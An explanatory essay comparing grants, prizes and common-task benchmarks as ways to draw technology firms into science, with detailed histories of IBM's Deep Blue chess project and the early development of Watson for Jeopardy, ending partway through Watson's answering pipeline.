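# Naming a public challenge to draw technology firms into science: chess, Jeopardy and protein folding compared

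## What a challenge problem is and how it differs from a grant or a prize

A challenge problem is a publicly stated task with an agreed test of whether, or how far, someone has succeeded. Beating the world chess champion is a challenge problem, but understanding intelligence is not, because nobody could say when the job was finished. People usually call a challenge problem a grand challenge when it is ambitious, widely known and likely to take years.

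Scientists have set one another such problems for centuries. Since the 1990s large technology firms have taken up a few of them. IBM built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of proteins almost as accurately as laboratories measure them. It did so at CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a test that academics have run every two years since 1994. In all three cases the test already existed, and the firm paid for a full-time team and more computing than an academic group could afford.

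A government or charity that states a problem well may get a rich company to pay for the solution. How good a bargain this is depends on what the company would have done anyway and on how alternatives such as a grant or a prize compare.

### Four ways to get a problem worked on

The usual way to get researchers to work on a problem is direct funding, in which an agency picks them and pays them in advance, by grant or contract. The agency bears the cost and nearly all of the risk, since it doesn't get its money back if the idea fails. In return, it can support work that has no defined endpoint and people who could not afford to work unpaid.

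With an inducement prize, a sponsor promises money to whoever first meets a stated goal, and pays nothing until somebody does. Competitors cover their own costs, and the losers get nothing back. The standard example is the British Longitude Prize of 1714, for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, point out that it went to John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, after many established scientists had failed to solve the problem. A grant agency in 1714 would probably not have picked him. The Fredkin Prize for computer chess was also an inducement prize, as is the Vesuvius Challenge, which in 2023 offered over $1 million for reading carbonised scrolls from Herculaneum using CT scans. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, a guide for funders, three entrants won the grand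 prize by training programs that picked out more than 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of one scroll.

A common task needs no prize. The sponsor provides a shared dataset, a shared scoring method and a neutral referee, and anyone may compete. The sponsor pays to state the challenge, referee it and publish the results. Competitors pay for their own attempts, unless someone funds them separately, and they carry the risk of failure.

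A common task often looks cheap because somebody else has already paid for the data. Renaissance Philanthropy cites an expert estimate that it would cost $15 billion to recreate the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold. Renaissance Philanthropy also thinks funders spend too little on datasets. A good dataset helps a whole field but does little for the team that built it, so researchers ask what they could assemble with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million and rarely ask which dataset would matter most.

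Finally, someone can name a problem and hope that others solve it. In June 1696 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli published a challenge to find the curve along which a bead would slide from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. He offered no money, only the prospect that solvers might "build for themselves eternal monuments among posterity". He had already solved the problem, so he could check the answers. Stolovitzky and colleagues recount that five correct solutions came in, including one, probably Newton's, that arrived anonymously with an English postmark. Bernoulli had only to publish an article, while the solvers put in their own time and effort. His only real risk was that nobody would answer.

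Programmes mix these instruments. The Vesuvius organisers offered a prize and also released shared data. The American defence research agency DARPA, where the common task became established, paid research teams by contract and then made them compete on the same test. When a mixed programme succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the money or the test caused the success.

### How a common task works

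In a speech recognition challenge, the organiser first defines a task narrow enough for a formula to grade, such as writing down the words in a recording. The organiser then collects recordings with correct transcripts and publicly releases some of both, which competitors use to build their systems. The remaining transcripts stay hidden. Competitors either run their systems on the matching recordings or submit their programs, and a referee with no stake in the outcome scores them all with the same formula and publishes the ranking.

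The score is usually an average. For a system *f* and *n* test items, where *x*ᵢ is an input and *y*ᵢ its correct answer,

error(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A system that gets 30 of 1,000 items wrong has an error of 3%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out conditions under which that 3% is a fair estimate of the system's error on new cases. The test items must be independent of the system, drawn at random from the same population as the new cases, and sufficiently numerous. Hiding the answers keeps the test independent of the system. In a blind test such as CASP, competitors cannot have seen the answers, because the laboratories that measured the structures have not yet published them.

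A challenge problem has a referee because researchers who grade their own work also choose the data and the scoring method, and even honest people tend to choose ones that make their work look good. Stolovitzky and colleagues call this the "self-assessment trap".

The framework grew out of distrust of AI research. AI researchers in the 1960s promised a great deal. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build much of an artificial visual system over one summer. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition as glamour and deceit, and by the linguist Mark Liberman's account American funding for both stopped between 1975 and 1986. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, revived it by promising sponsors that they could measure progress. The government's standards institute,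 now called NIST, did the scoring. Church and Hestness (2019) judge in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

Stolovitzky and colleagues say DARPA adopted the approach in 1986, for machine translation, while Freiesleben and Zezulka put it in the late 1980s. They also mention a forerunner, Bill Highleyman, who worked out many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed the dataset to other researchers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, give much of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM, which supplied data, so a large firm was involved almost from the start.

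The scores let researchers who had once had results twice a year test an idea every hour. Liberman adds that many groups joined without any DARPA money, because taking part had become valuable in itself. This is an insider's recollection without a count, but it is an early sign that a test can attract work its sponsor has not paid for.

ImageNet is the best-known later case, a university contest whose 2012 winners were hired by Google. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who moved to Stanford during the project, led the creation of a collection of over 14 million photographs, which online gig workers labelled for small payments. Li has said that the project won none of the federal grants she applied for. From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, sponsored by two universities, Google and Facebook. Entrants trained their programs on over a million photographs in 1,000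 categories, then were tested on photographs whose labels were hidden. The score was how often the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 three researchers from the University of Toronto cut it to 16.4% with AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many layers of numerical weights). One of them had trained it on two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. By March 2013 Google had given the Toronto group $600,000 and bought the trio's new company, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, against 21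 in the previous three years together. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Firms were already working on the problem before AlexNet, and teams from NEC's and Xerox's laboratories had won in 2010 and 2011, but the 2012 result gave Google public proof of which academics to hire.

Raji and colleagues complain that researchers came to treat ImageNet scores as a measure of machine vision in general, although the framework's inventors meant it for narrow, practical tasks such as transcribing speech. A team can win a challenge without solving the problem that the test stood for, and with Watson that gap turned out to be expensive.

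### The idea reaches AI, with a warning attached

AI researchers were asking for challenge problems by name before Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. At the AAAI conference in Portland in August 1996, Bart Selman, then at AT&T, moderated a panel whose members each had to propose ambitious but concrete problems that had a good chance of being solved within five to ten years. The introduction to *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996) takes Deep Blue as the model. Its team had focused on one goal, made visible progress and taught the field that brute-force search could beat more sophisticated methods, though many researchers disliked that lesson.

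The panel's proposals show how hard it is to write a good challenge problem. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon wanted programs that would turn the web into the world's largest knowledge base. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted systems that could make decisions on their own over long periods in a changing world. Both goals were worthwhile, but they didn't come with a test. Nils Nilsson of Stanford came closest, proposing a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. But the robot had to do whatever a person might "reasonably" expect of it, which a referee would have had trouble judging.

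Rodney Brooks of MIT warned on the panel that when one approach does moderately well, researchers crowd into it and other promising lines of research end too soon. He gave the example of speech recognition, where every competitive system relied on a statistical technique called hidden Markov models, although he doubted that people understand speech that way. Another example was chess, where programs won by searching enormous trees of possible moves. Brooks asked for a program that played as a human does, and added that tree search "just cannot cut it" with the board game Go.

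The later record partly supports Brooks. Kenneth Church, who had helped bring data and measurement back into language research in the 1990s, wrote in 2011 that he and his allies had only wanted their approach to be included, but that "now there is no longer much room for anything else". Church and Hestness reprint the remark in their survey. But ImageNet also revived neural networks, which AI researchers had largely rejected by the early 1970s. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used them before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. A public score let three outsiders win an argument they had been losing for years, and the field then adopted their approach. A challenge seems to concentrate research on one approach while also making that approach easier to displace.

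In Britain the UK Computing Research Committee, an expert group of computer scientists, tried to say which problems deserve the name of grand challenge. The committee's thirteen tests appear in BCS's *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, on the website of the British professional body for computing. They fall into five groups:

- **Scientific depth.** The problem comes from curiosity about the foundations or limits of a subject, or from the ambition to build something new. It needs tools that do not exist at the start, and it should break with old habits of thought.
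- **A visible finish.** Anyone can see how far the work has got, and there are useful stopping points on the way in case the whole project fails.
- **Standing.** Nearly all researchers in the field support it, including those who will get nothing out of it. It is international, the public can understand it, and it has been around for a long time.
- **Organisation.** Teams plan some of the work together, and they also compete, with clear rules about who is ahead.
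- **Distance from the market.** Ordinary commercial progress is unlikely to get there by itself.

The committee did not expect any challenge to pass every test. Among its examples, it judged that a championship chess program was "completed", a Go program of professional standard was "too difficult", and translation from Russian to English had "failed" in the 1960s. The page is undated but must be older than 2012, because it describes physicists as still looking for the Higgs boson. Neural networks have since beaten champion Go players, and people now take instant machine translation for granted. If a committee of experts could misjudge feasibility this much, a funder should be wary of dropping a challenge merely because specialists call it hopeless.

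### What naming has to add

According to the committee's text, scientists formulate a grand challenge as a focus for research "that they wish to pursue in any case". If so, naming the problem may help them coordinate, but it adds little else to what they would have done anyway. Any large gain would then have to come from people who would otherwise be working on something else, and a technology firm with money to spare is the obvious candidate.

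*Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) argues that critical problems can "galvanize major efforts", and there were major efforts around ImageNet. But a challenge does not always cause the effort that follows it, and enthusiasts tend not to check whether it did. Additionality is the part of a firm's effort that would not have happened without the challenge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm spends $50 million on a named problem and would have spent $40 million if nobody had named it. The additionality is $10 million. If running the challenge cost the public $1 million, each public dollar brought in ten private dollars, rather than the fifty you would get by counting all of the firm's spending.

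Nobody can observe the $40 million, so it has to be inferred from what the firm was already working on, the reasons its staff gave at the time, and similar challenges that firms ignored. Where the extra $10 million came from also matters. If the firm moved good people off equally useful work, science as a whole may not have gained, even though the named problem did.

The committee's last criterion, that ordinary commercial progress should be unlikely to solve the problem, is nearly a test of additionality, but applying it means guessing about the future. The results for chess, Jeopardy and protein folding are known, so we can ask instead whether naming the challenge brought in money and effort that would not otherwise have come.

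## Chess: the Fredkin Prize, IBM and Deep Blue

Computer scientists worked on chess for decades before anyone offered them a prize for it. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a paper on how to program a computer to play. According to UC Irvine's *A brief history of computer game programs* (1997), he conceded that the question was "perhaps of no practical importance" but thought it worth attempting for its theoretical interest. Chess was a good test because most people took skill at it as a sign of intelligence, its rules are exact, and the result is clear. *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, credits the first complete chess program to an IBM engineer, Alex Bernstein, in 1957. Beating the world champion became one of the early goals of AI. Researchers made many optimistic predictions about it, but according to Schaeffer it took almost 50 years.

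### A finish line, and a way to measure the distance

The first American championship for chess computers, held in 1970 with six entrants, became an annual event. According to ChessBase, its organisers wanted publicity and support for research, a chance to exchange ideas, and a measure of progress. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said he thought the tournaments drove the field because each team rushed to improve its program beforehand, and then everybody met and compared notes. This openness faded once companies began entering programs they hoped to sell.

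Chess also came with a ready-made score. Players have ratings that rise and fall with their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a game between them will go. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. A national master in the United States has a rating of at least 2200, and in 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2820, so anyone could see how far the machines still had to go. Campbell recalled that sceptics kept predicting that programs would level off, first at 2200, then at 2400, then at 2500, and redrew the graph each time a program passed the predicted level.

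In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin put up $100,000 for the first computer to beat the world champion under standard tournament conditions. Carnegie Mellon University ran the competition, which also had smaller prizes for earlier milestones. Bell Labs' machine Belle won $5,000 in 1983 for playing at master level, and Time reported a further $10,000 prize for the first computer to achieve a grandmaster's rating.

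The conditions ruled out easy wins. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, notes that a computer beat a grandmaster in 1977 at blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, but that no computer did so at regulation speed for another 11 years. A match is also harder to win than a single game, because a human opponent learns. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of about its own strength who knew what computers were bad at.

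### From a student project to IBM

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who wrote that 1999 article, came to Carnegie Mellon from Taiwan to study chip design. There he read about Belle, which gained roughly 200 rating points for each extra ply it searched (a ply is a move by one player). Belle was about 800 points short of the world champion, so searching four more plies, or about a thousand times as many positions, might close the gap. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu recalled that the obvious experiment was to build a Belle a thousand times faster, but that he and his office mates doubted speed alone would be enough.

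Another group at Carnegie Mellon, under the former correspondence chess champion Hans Berliner, was already building a chess machine called Hitech, with a chip for each of the 64 squares. Hsu thought one chip could do the work of all 64. He fell out with Berliner over the idea and designed the chip himself in about six months. Other students wrote the software, and they entered the machine, ChipTest, in the 1986 computer championship after seven weeks' preparation. It won half its games. A year later it won the tournament, and Hsu's adviser found about $5,000 for a successor, which Hsu named Deep Thought after the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Campbell, who worked on both Hitech and Deep Thought, remembered the students scrounging parts from around the department and borrowing a workstation.

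In May 1988 Deep Thought tied for second in a tournament with more than 20 masters, ahead of Hitech, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*. Later that year Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. It averaged a rating above 2650 over 25 games, which won the students the $10,000 prize.

EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* states that Hsu set out to win the prize, but his own account gives a different motive. He gave up a planned thesis on printer chips for Chinese characters, which he thought would make money, because chess was "one shot at making history". The goal seems to have mattered a good deal more to him than the prize money. The public also paid for part of the early work without ever funding a chess programme, since Hsu had his chip made through MOSIS, a government-backed service that manufactured small batches of chips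 for universities.

Peter Brown, an IBM employee taking a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, told his managers about the students' work on Deep Thought. In 1989 IBM hired Hsu, Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman to build a machine that could beat Kasparov, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. Campbell thought the managers expected to gain good researchers and some work on parallel computing, in which many processors share a job. He thought they also expected that a win would bring what IBM called "luster", meaning prestige among scientists and the public. The project then ran for seven years without direct revenue, which Campbell considered unusual.

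Campbell, whom IBM had hired, was recalling this 16 years later and didn't know exactly who had made the decision. But he believed that IBM would have wanted the team whatever they worked on. If he was right, the company would have paid some of those salaries anyway, and the challenge mainly changed what three talented engineers worked on. The spending on custom chips, grandmasters and matches is easier to attribute to chess.

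### How Deep Blue chose a move

Chess programs of that era all followed a scheme Shannon had outlined. The program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on down to some limit. It gives each position at the end of a line a number, for instance +1 if it is a pawn ahead. Then it works backwards to find the value *V* of every earlier position *p*:

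- at the limit, *V*(*p*) = *E*(*p*), where *E* is the evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead
- if the machine is to move, *V*(*p*) is the largest value among the positions one move on
- if the opponent is to move, *V*(*p*) is the smallest of those values

The program assumes that the opponent will always make the strongest reply, so it picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome.

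Two refinements make this practical. The first, alpha-beta pruning, lets the program reject a move once it finds one reply that refutes it, such as a reply that wins the program's queen, without checking the others. If the program examines the best moves first, it can search roughly twice as deep for the same effort. The second is to continue past the depth limit while pieces are still capturing each other, since stopping halfway through an exchange gives a false count of material. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this was worth as much as four extra plies, for only two to four times the work.

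Deep Blue applied the scheme on a large scale. The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 of Hsu's new chess chips, 480 in all. These figures come from Hsu, who designed the machine; reports at the time gave 32 and 512. In a typical 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips did the last four. Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory examine about a billion a second, but in practice the machine examined 200 million, or nearly 40 billion in the three minutes it had for a move.

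Much of the loss occurs because a chess search is hard to divide among processors. Pruning depends on what the program has already found elsewhere, so a processor that starts too early wastes time on lines that another is about to rule out. This problem had the clearest research interest of any part of the project, and Campbell had written his master's thesis on it. The software also searched forcing lines, in which a player has few sensible replies, much deeper than other lines, to about 40 plies.

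The evaluation function took the most human work. Hsu had designed each chip to recognise patterns on the board, about 8,000 by Campbell's estimate. The software set how much each pattern counted, so the team could adjust these weights without making new chips. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster whom IBM hired full time in August 1996, played against the machine every day and took back moves until he found a weakness. Someone then had to work out whether the search or the evaluation was at fault, or whether Benjamin was mistaken. Campbell called the process slow and painful, and it took up most of his time.

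Beginners learn to put a rook on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns on it. One of Benjamin's lessons was that it can be better to line up pieces behind a file that is still closed and choose when to open it. Hsu added a bonus for that to the chip, and in the second game of the 1997 match Deep Blue did this, keeping Kasparov on the defensive throughout.

Deep Blue used a book of opening moves prepared with grandmasters and tables of exact results for endings with five or fewer pieces. In the team's own technical paper, *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to the chip, the parallel search, the deep search of forcing lines, the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The paper came out in a journal in 2002, five years after the match.

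### Two matches with Kasparov

Deep Thought had lost easily to Kasparov in a fast two-game match in 1989. The first match under tournament conditions took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, with a prize fund of $500,000. The team had received its working chips about three weeks earlier, and programming errors crashed the machine during play. Deep Blue nevertheless won the first game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under those conditions. Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the match 4–2.

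The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York, for $1.1 million, with $700,000 going to the winner. Most experts expected Kasparov to win comfortably. Campbell knew that the new machine was much better, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, even he and his colleagues did not expect it to win. Kasparov won the first game and resigned the second. The next day his helpers told him that he had resigned in a position he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice on the eighth move and resigned after 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match 3½ to 2½.

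Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), two computer scientists who watched the games, guessed in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov said much later that he had done it on purpose, because he assumed that a machine would not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight (Chessprogramming wiki, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*).

The result met Fredkin's condition, and in July Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Joseph Hoane split the $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. But it was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Only three of the six games had a winner, and Deep Blue won two of them. In three decisive games between equal players, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his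 chances. They also noted that "IBM bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it", since a human challenger would have had to qualify.

A more serious problem for a public test was that IBM was both a player and the sponsor, so it paid all the officials. Kasparov complained about this, and hinted that a human had chosen one of the machine's moves in the second game. Schaeffer and Plaat found that Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on that move, five times its usual allowance, because its first choice had begun to look worse. Campbell said in 2005 that newer programs could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue made. The cheating charge therefore looks wrong. But an independent organiser would have settled it within days, whereas IBM released the full logs only after retiring the machine.

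### What IBM spent and what it got back

Reliable figures for IBM's spending are hard to find. The commonly repeated figure comes from a newspaper report for the tenth anniversary, *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007), which puts the cost at "about $5 million" without explaining what that includes. A rough check suggests that it could cover the staff and little more. Three to six people working for seven years comes to between 20 and 40 person-years, which would cost $3 million to $6 million at an assumed $150,000 per person-year, including overheads. A supercomputer at its market price, the staging in Manhattan and the advertising would all be extra. IBM paid Kasparov $400,000 of the $1.1 million prize fund in 1997 and, because its own machine won, kept the other $700,000 for its research budget.

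Fredkin's three prizes totaled $115,000. If IBM spent $5 million because of them, each prize dollar drew in about $43. That is a generous upper limit, since it attributes all of IBM's spending to the prizes, and there is no sign that a company able to offer $1.1 million for a single match cared about winning $100,000. The prizes served mostly to give everyone a definition of success, which stayed in place for 17 years.

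IBM's return on the matches was publicity. Schaeffer and Plaat report the company's own estimates of "free favorable advertising", which were $250 million from the 1996 match, which it lost, and $500 million from the 1997 one. Such figures are usually what the same amount of space would have cost as advertising, and they don't show that the coverage sold any computers. EBSCO's article says supercomputer sales boomed but gives no numbers. Even if the estimates are ten times too high, the publicity was worth many times the reported cost, which is probably the best explanation of why IBM agreed to a second match.

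A stronger claim is that the win added billions to IBM's market value. Schaeffer and Plaat mention that the shares rose by more than $4 after the second game and by more than $10 over the match, to a record high. Neither figure accounts for movements in the wider market. The second game was on a Sunday, and on the Monday the Dow Jones average of 30 large American companies rose by about 2%. IBM's shares then stood at roughly $165, so a rise in line with the market would have added more than $3 that day. Over May, the S&P 500, a broader index, rose by about 6%, equivalent to about $10 on an IBM share.

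IBM also carried out a two-for-one share split that month, which halved the quoted price, so comparisons of the price before and after are meaningless unless they adjust for it. With around 500 million shares before the split, a $10 rise was worth $5 billion, ten times IBM's own estimate of what the publicity was worth. Deep Blue may have helped a little, but most of the rise can be explained without it. Some retellings even claim that the match rescued the share price. *IBM unveiled its Deep Blue chess supercomputer prototype 30 years ago today* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) describes the price beforehand as "dire", but it was not dire if a $10 rise was enough to take it to a record.

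### The complaint about brute force

A month after the match, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", published the best-known criticism of the match in *Science*. Researchers liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple organism for studying a complicated subject. McCarthy answered that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science but mostly very fast flies.

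In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued that chess shaped which questions AI researchers asked, just as fruit flies had done in genetics. Regular tournaments rewarded whatever methods would win the next one, which favoured deep search over attempts to understand how people play.

Accounts from the people who built the machines largely support this. Campbell said that David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the leading program of the 1970s, first gave it rules for deciding which moves deserved attention. It played better when they dropped the rules and searched every move, and others copied them. Campbell called this, in some sense, "a step back for AI", though good engineering. Hsu said more bluntly that the team had started out caring about speed, not intelligence. During the match IBM avoided describing Deep Blue as artificial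 intelligence, but its website now presents the win as heralding machines that "could simulate human thinking".

Hsu answered the charge that Deep Blue relied only on speed. The 1996 machine already searched 100 million positions a second, and Kasparov beat it by exploiting gaps in its chess knowledge. For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they spent the time on the evaluation function. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks IBM just bought a bigger computer, but it does little to answer McCarthy, because people had put in the chess knowledge by hand and hardly any of it was useful for anything else.

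In another defence, Campbell told New (2016), in *5 Qs for Murray Campbell, Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM*, that the match was when many people first realised a computer could succeed at something they thought required intelligence. Beyond public relations, the match had scientific value because it showed that early researchers were wrong to suppose that a program able to match the best human players would have captured the essence of intelligence. However, this finding also made chess look like a worse choice of problem than it had in 1980.

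If there was a fault, it was in the wording of the challenge. Fredkin offered the prize for a win and set no conditions on the method, so engineers took the most direct approach. A sponsor who wanted a theory of human thought would have needed a different test. Rodney Brooks's 1996 request for a program that played as people do shows how hard it would have been to write one that a referee could apply.

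### What happened to the machine

Kasparov immediately demanded a winner-take-all rematch of ten games, organised by someone other than IBM. IBM declined because, according to Hsu, the press would have found a second win less interesting. The company had much more to lose than to gain from playing again. IBM moved the team to other work, and Deep Blue never competed again and ended up at the Smithsonian, the American national museum.

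IBM says the technology was later used in financial modelling, data mining and drug research, and in later supercomputers, including Blue Gene. A retrospective in The Conversation says Deep Blue showed that an ordinary parallel computer could control hundreds of chips built for one purpose, and that engineers later used purpose-built chips to simulate the movement of molecules. Such chips would have cost too much for finance and data mining, so Deep Blue contributed at most some experience in splitting a problem among many processors to those fields. Even this contribution is easy to overstate, because parallel computing was already a business. The RS/6000 SP was a commercial product that the chess team had borrowed, and IBM had sold at least one with more than 4,000 processors by the time Hsu wrote his article.

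Other chess programs soon caught up with Deep Blue. In 2003 Kasparov drew matches with two of them, Deep Fritz and Deep Junior, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik. By 2007 its home version cost $137.50. Campbell thought Deep Blue had been several years ahead of the trend for ordinary computers, and the dates suggest a lead of about nine years. IBM's money brought the result forward by that much, but chess players and software companies would have reached it anyway with cheaper machines.

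## Jeopardy: how IBM chose a quiz show, and what became of Watson

With chess, IBM took up a goal that researchers had pursued for decades and for which Edward Fredkin had promised a prize. IBM chose Jeopardy itself, though nobody outside the company had asked for a computer that could play it, and then had to persuade a television producer to hold the test.

On Jeopardy, three contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject. Each clue is a statement, and the contestant replies with a question, such as "What is Ritalin?" The first to press a buzzer gets to answer. A right answer earns the value of the clue and a wrong one loses it, so a good player has to judge quickly whether an answer is worth risking.

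### Looking for the next Deep Blue

Deep Blue had brought IBM enormous publicity but no product to sell, according to Thompson's *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?* (2010). In the mid-2000s the company's executives wanted a project that would attract as much attention and also meet a business need. Companies with large collections of documents, such as law firms and help desks, were an obvious market for a machine that could answer questions.

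Paul Horn, the director of IBM Research, had been pressing Charles Lickel, a manager, for ideas, according to Digital Tonto's *How IBM Is Building A Business Around Watson* (2016). In 2004 Lickel was at dinner with colleagues when the other diners left their tables to crowd around the televisions. Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* says they were watching Ken Jennings during his run of 74 straight wins on Jeopardy. Lickel suggested building a computer that could compete on the show.

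Executives offered the idea around the company for a couple of years, but no one took it up. Chess has exact rules, whereas Jeopardy clues are full of puns and allusions, and most of IBM's researchers thought the game was too hard. Failure would also be very public. David Ferrucci, the language researcher who finally took the project on, recalled people telling him many times that he was "mucking with the IBM brand", according to Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*.

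Writing later in a NASA magazine, Ferrucci said he was the only person willing to do it. He told the scientists he was recruiting that they could publish five years' worth of papers without touching any of the big questions. He also worried that somebody else would get there first, "and then bang, you are irrelevant", he told Thompson. At the end of 2006 his group did a feasibility study and concluded that the job would take three to five years. In a 2011 talk, which IBM Research's *Dave Ferrucci at Computer History Museum* quotes, he said of that estimate, "I kind of just guessed." The study may have given him good reasons to think a win was possible, but it could hardly have shown when. In 2007 his managers gave him the three to five years and a team of 15.

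### What public money had already built

By then the American government had been paying for research on question answering for years. NIST, the standards agency, ran the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a common task that included a question-answering contest. Competitors received about a million documents and 500 plainly worded questions, and had a week to find the answers. According to Thompson, the best systems in such contests answered about 70% of the questions correctly, and many of the others did far worse.

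The government also funded the work directly, through a programme called AQUAINT (Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence). According to NIST's *Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence*, the programme aimed to give intelligence analysts and similar users timely, focused answers to complex questions. ARDA, a government research organisation set up in 1998, sponsored it. The call for proposals that the National Business Center (2003) issued in August 2003 was already for a second phase, though some accounts date the programme to that year.

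IBM's entry in the TREC contests, PIQUANT, came partly out of AQUAINT. Four people worked on it for six years. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) ranks it among the top three to five TREC systems, although it answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

Boris Katz, an MIT researcher in the same programme, said that by the middle of it "pretty much everything that is used in Watson was already invented" (Hardesty, 2011, *The Brains Behind Watson*). Katz had some reason to stress this, since he had developed one of the systems whose ideas IBM borrowed. But he also said that IBM carried out the known techniques "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did". Ferrucci broadly agreed that Watson drew on earlier work. In his slides for a 2010 presentation, also called *Building Watson*, he partly credited government funding for IBM having an experienced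 team and a competitive system to start from.

The contests were cheap. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put American public support for information retrieval research at about $29 million over two decades. NIST commissioned *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) and quotes its finding that every dollar the agency and its partners invested brought researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. That is a respectable return, but it does not measure how much extra money firms such as IBM spent because of TREC. The public programmes clearly trained the people and developed the methods, so anyone who credits Watson to a well-chosen challenge should include AQUAINT's funding in the cost.

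### Starting from 13%

Ferrucci's team first spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to Jeopardy and tried it on 500 old clues, of which it got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time. A system from Carnegie Mellon University did about as badly. The stored texts contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, so the difficulty was finding and recognising them.

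To see whether databases of presidents, rivers, films and so on could supply the answers, the team took 20,000 clues and noted the word in each that gave the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver". They found 2,500 different types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Looking the answer up in a database worked for fewer than 2%, so the machine would have to get nearly everything from ordinary text.

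### How Watson answered a clue

The team's design, called DeepQA, combined more than 100 techniques, most already familiar to researchers, and learned from past clues how much weight to give each one. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

Watson began by analysing the clue. Several programs worked out the grammar and looked for the focus, the part that the answer would replace. Here the focus is "He", so the answer is probably a man, and replacing "He" with his name gives a statement that Watson could check.

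Next, Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles, books and other texts, and collected several hundred possible answers. It had no internet connection during play. The engineers deliberately kept this list long, because Watson could not recover a right answer it missed at this stage. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Quick checks then cut the list to roughly 100.

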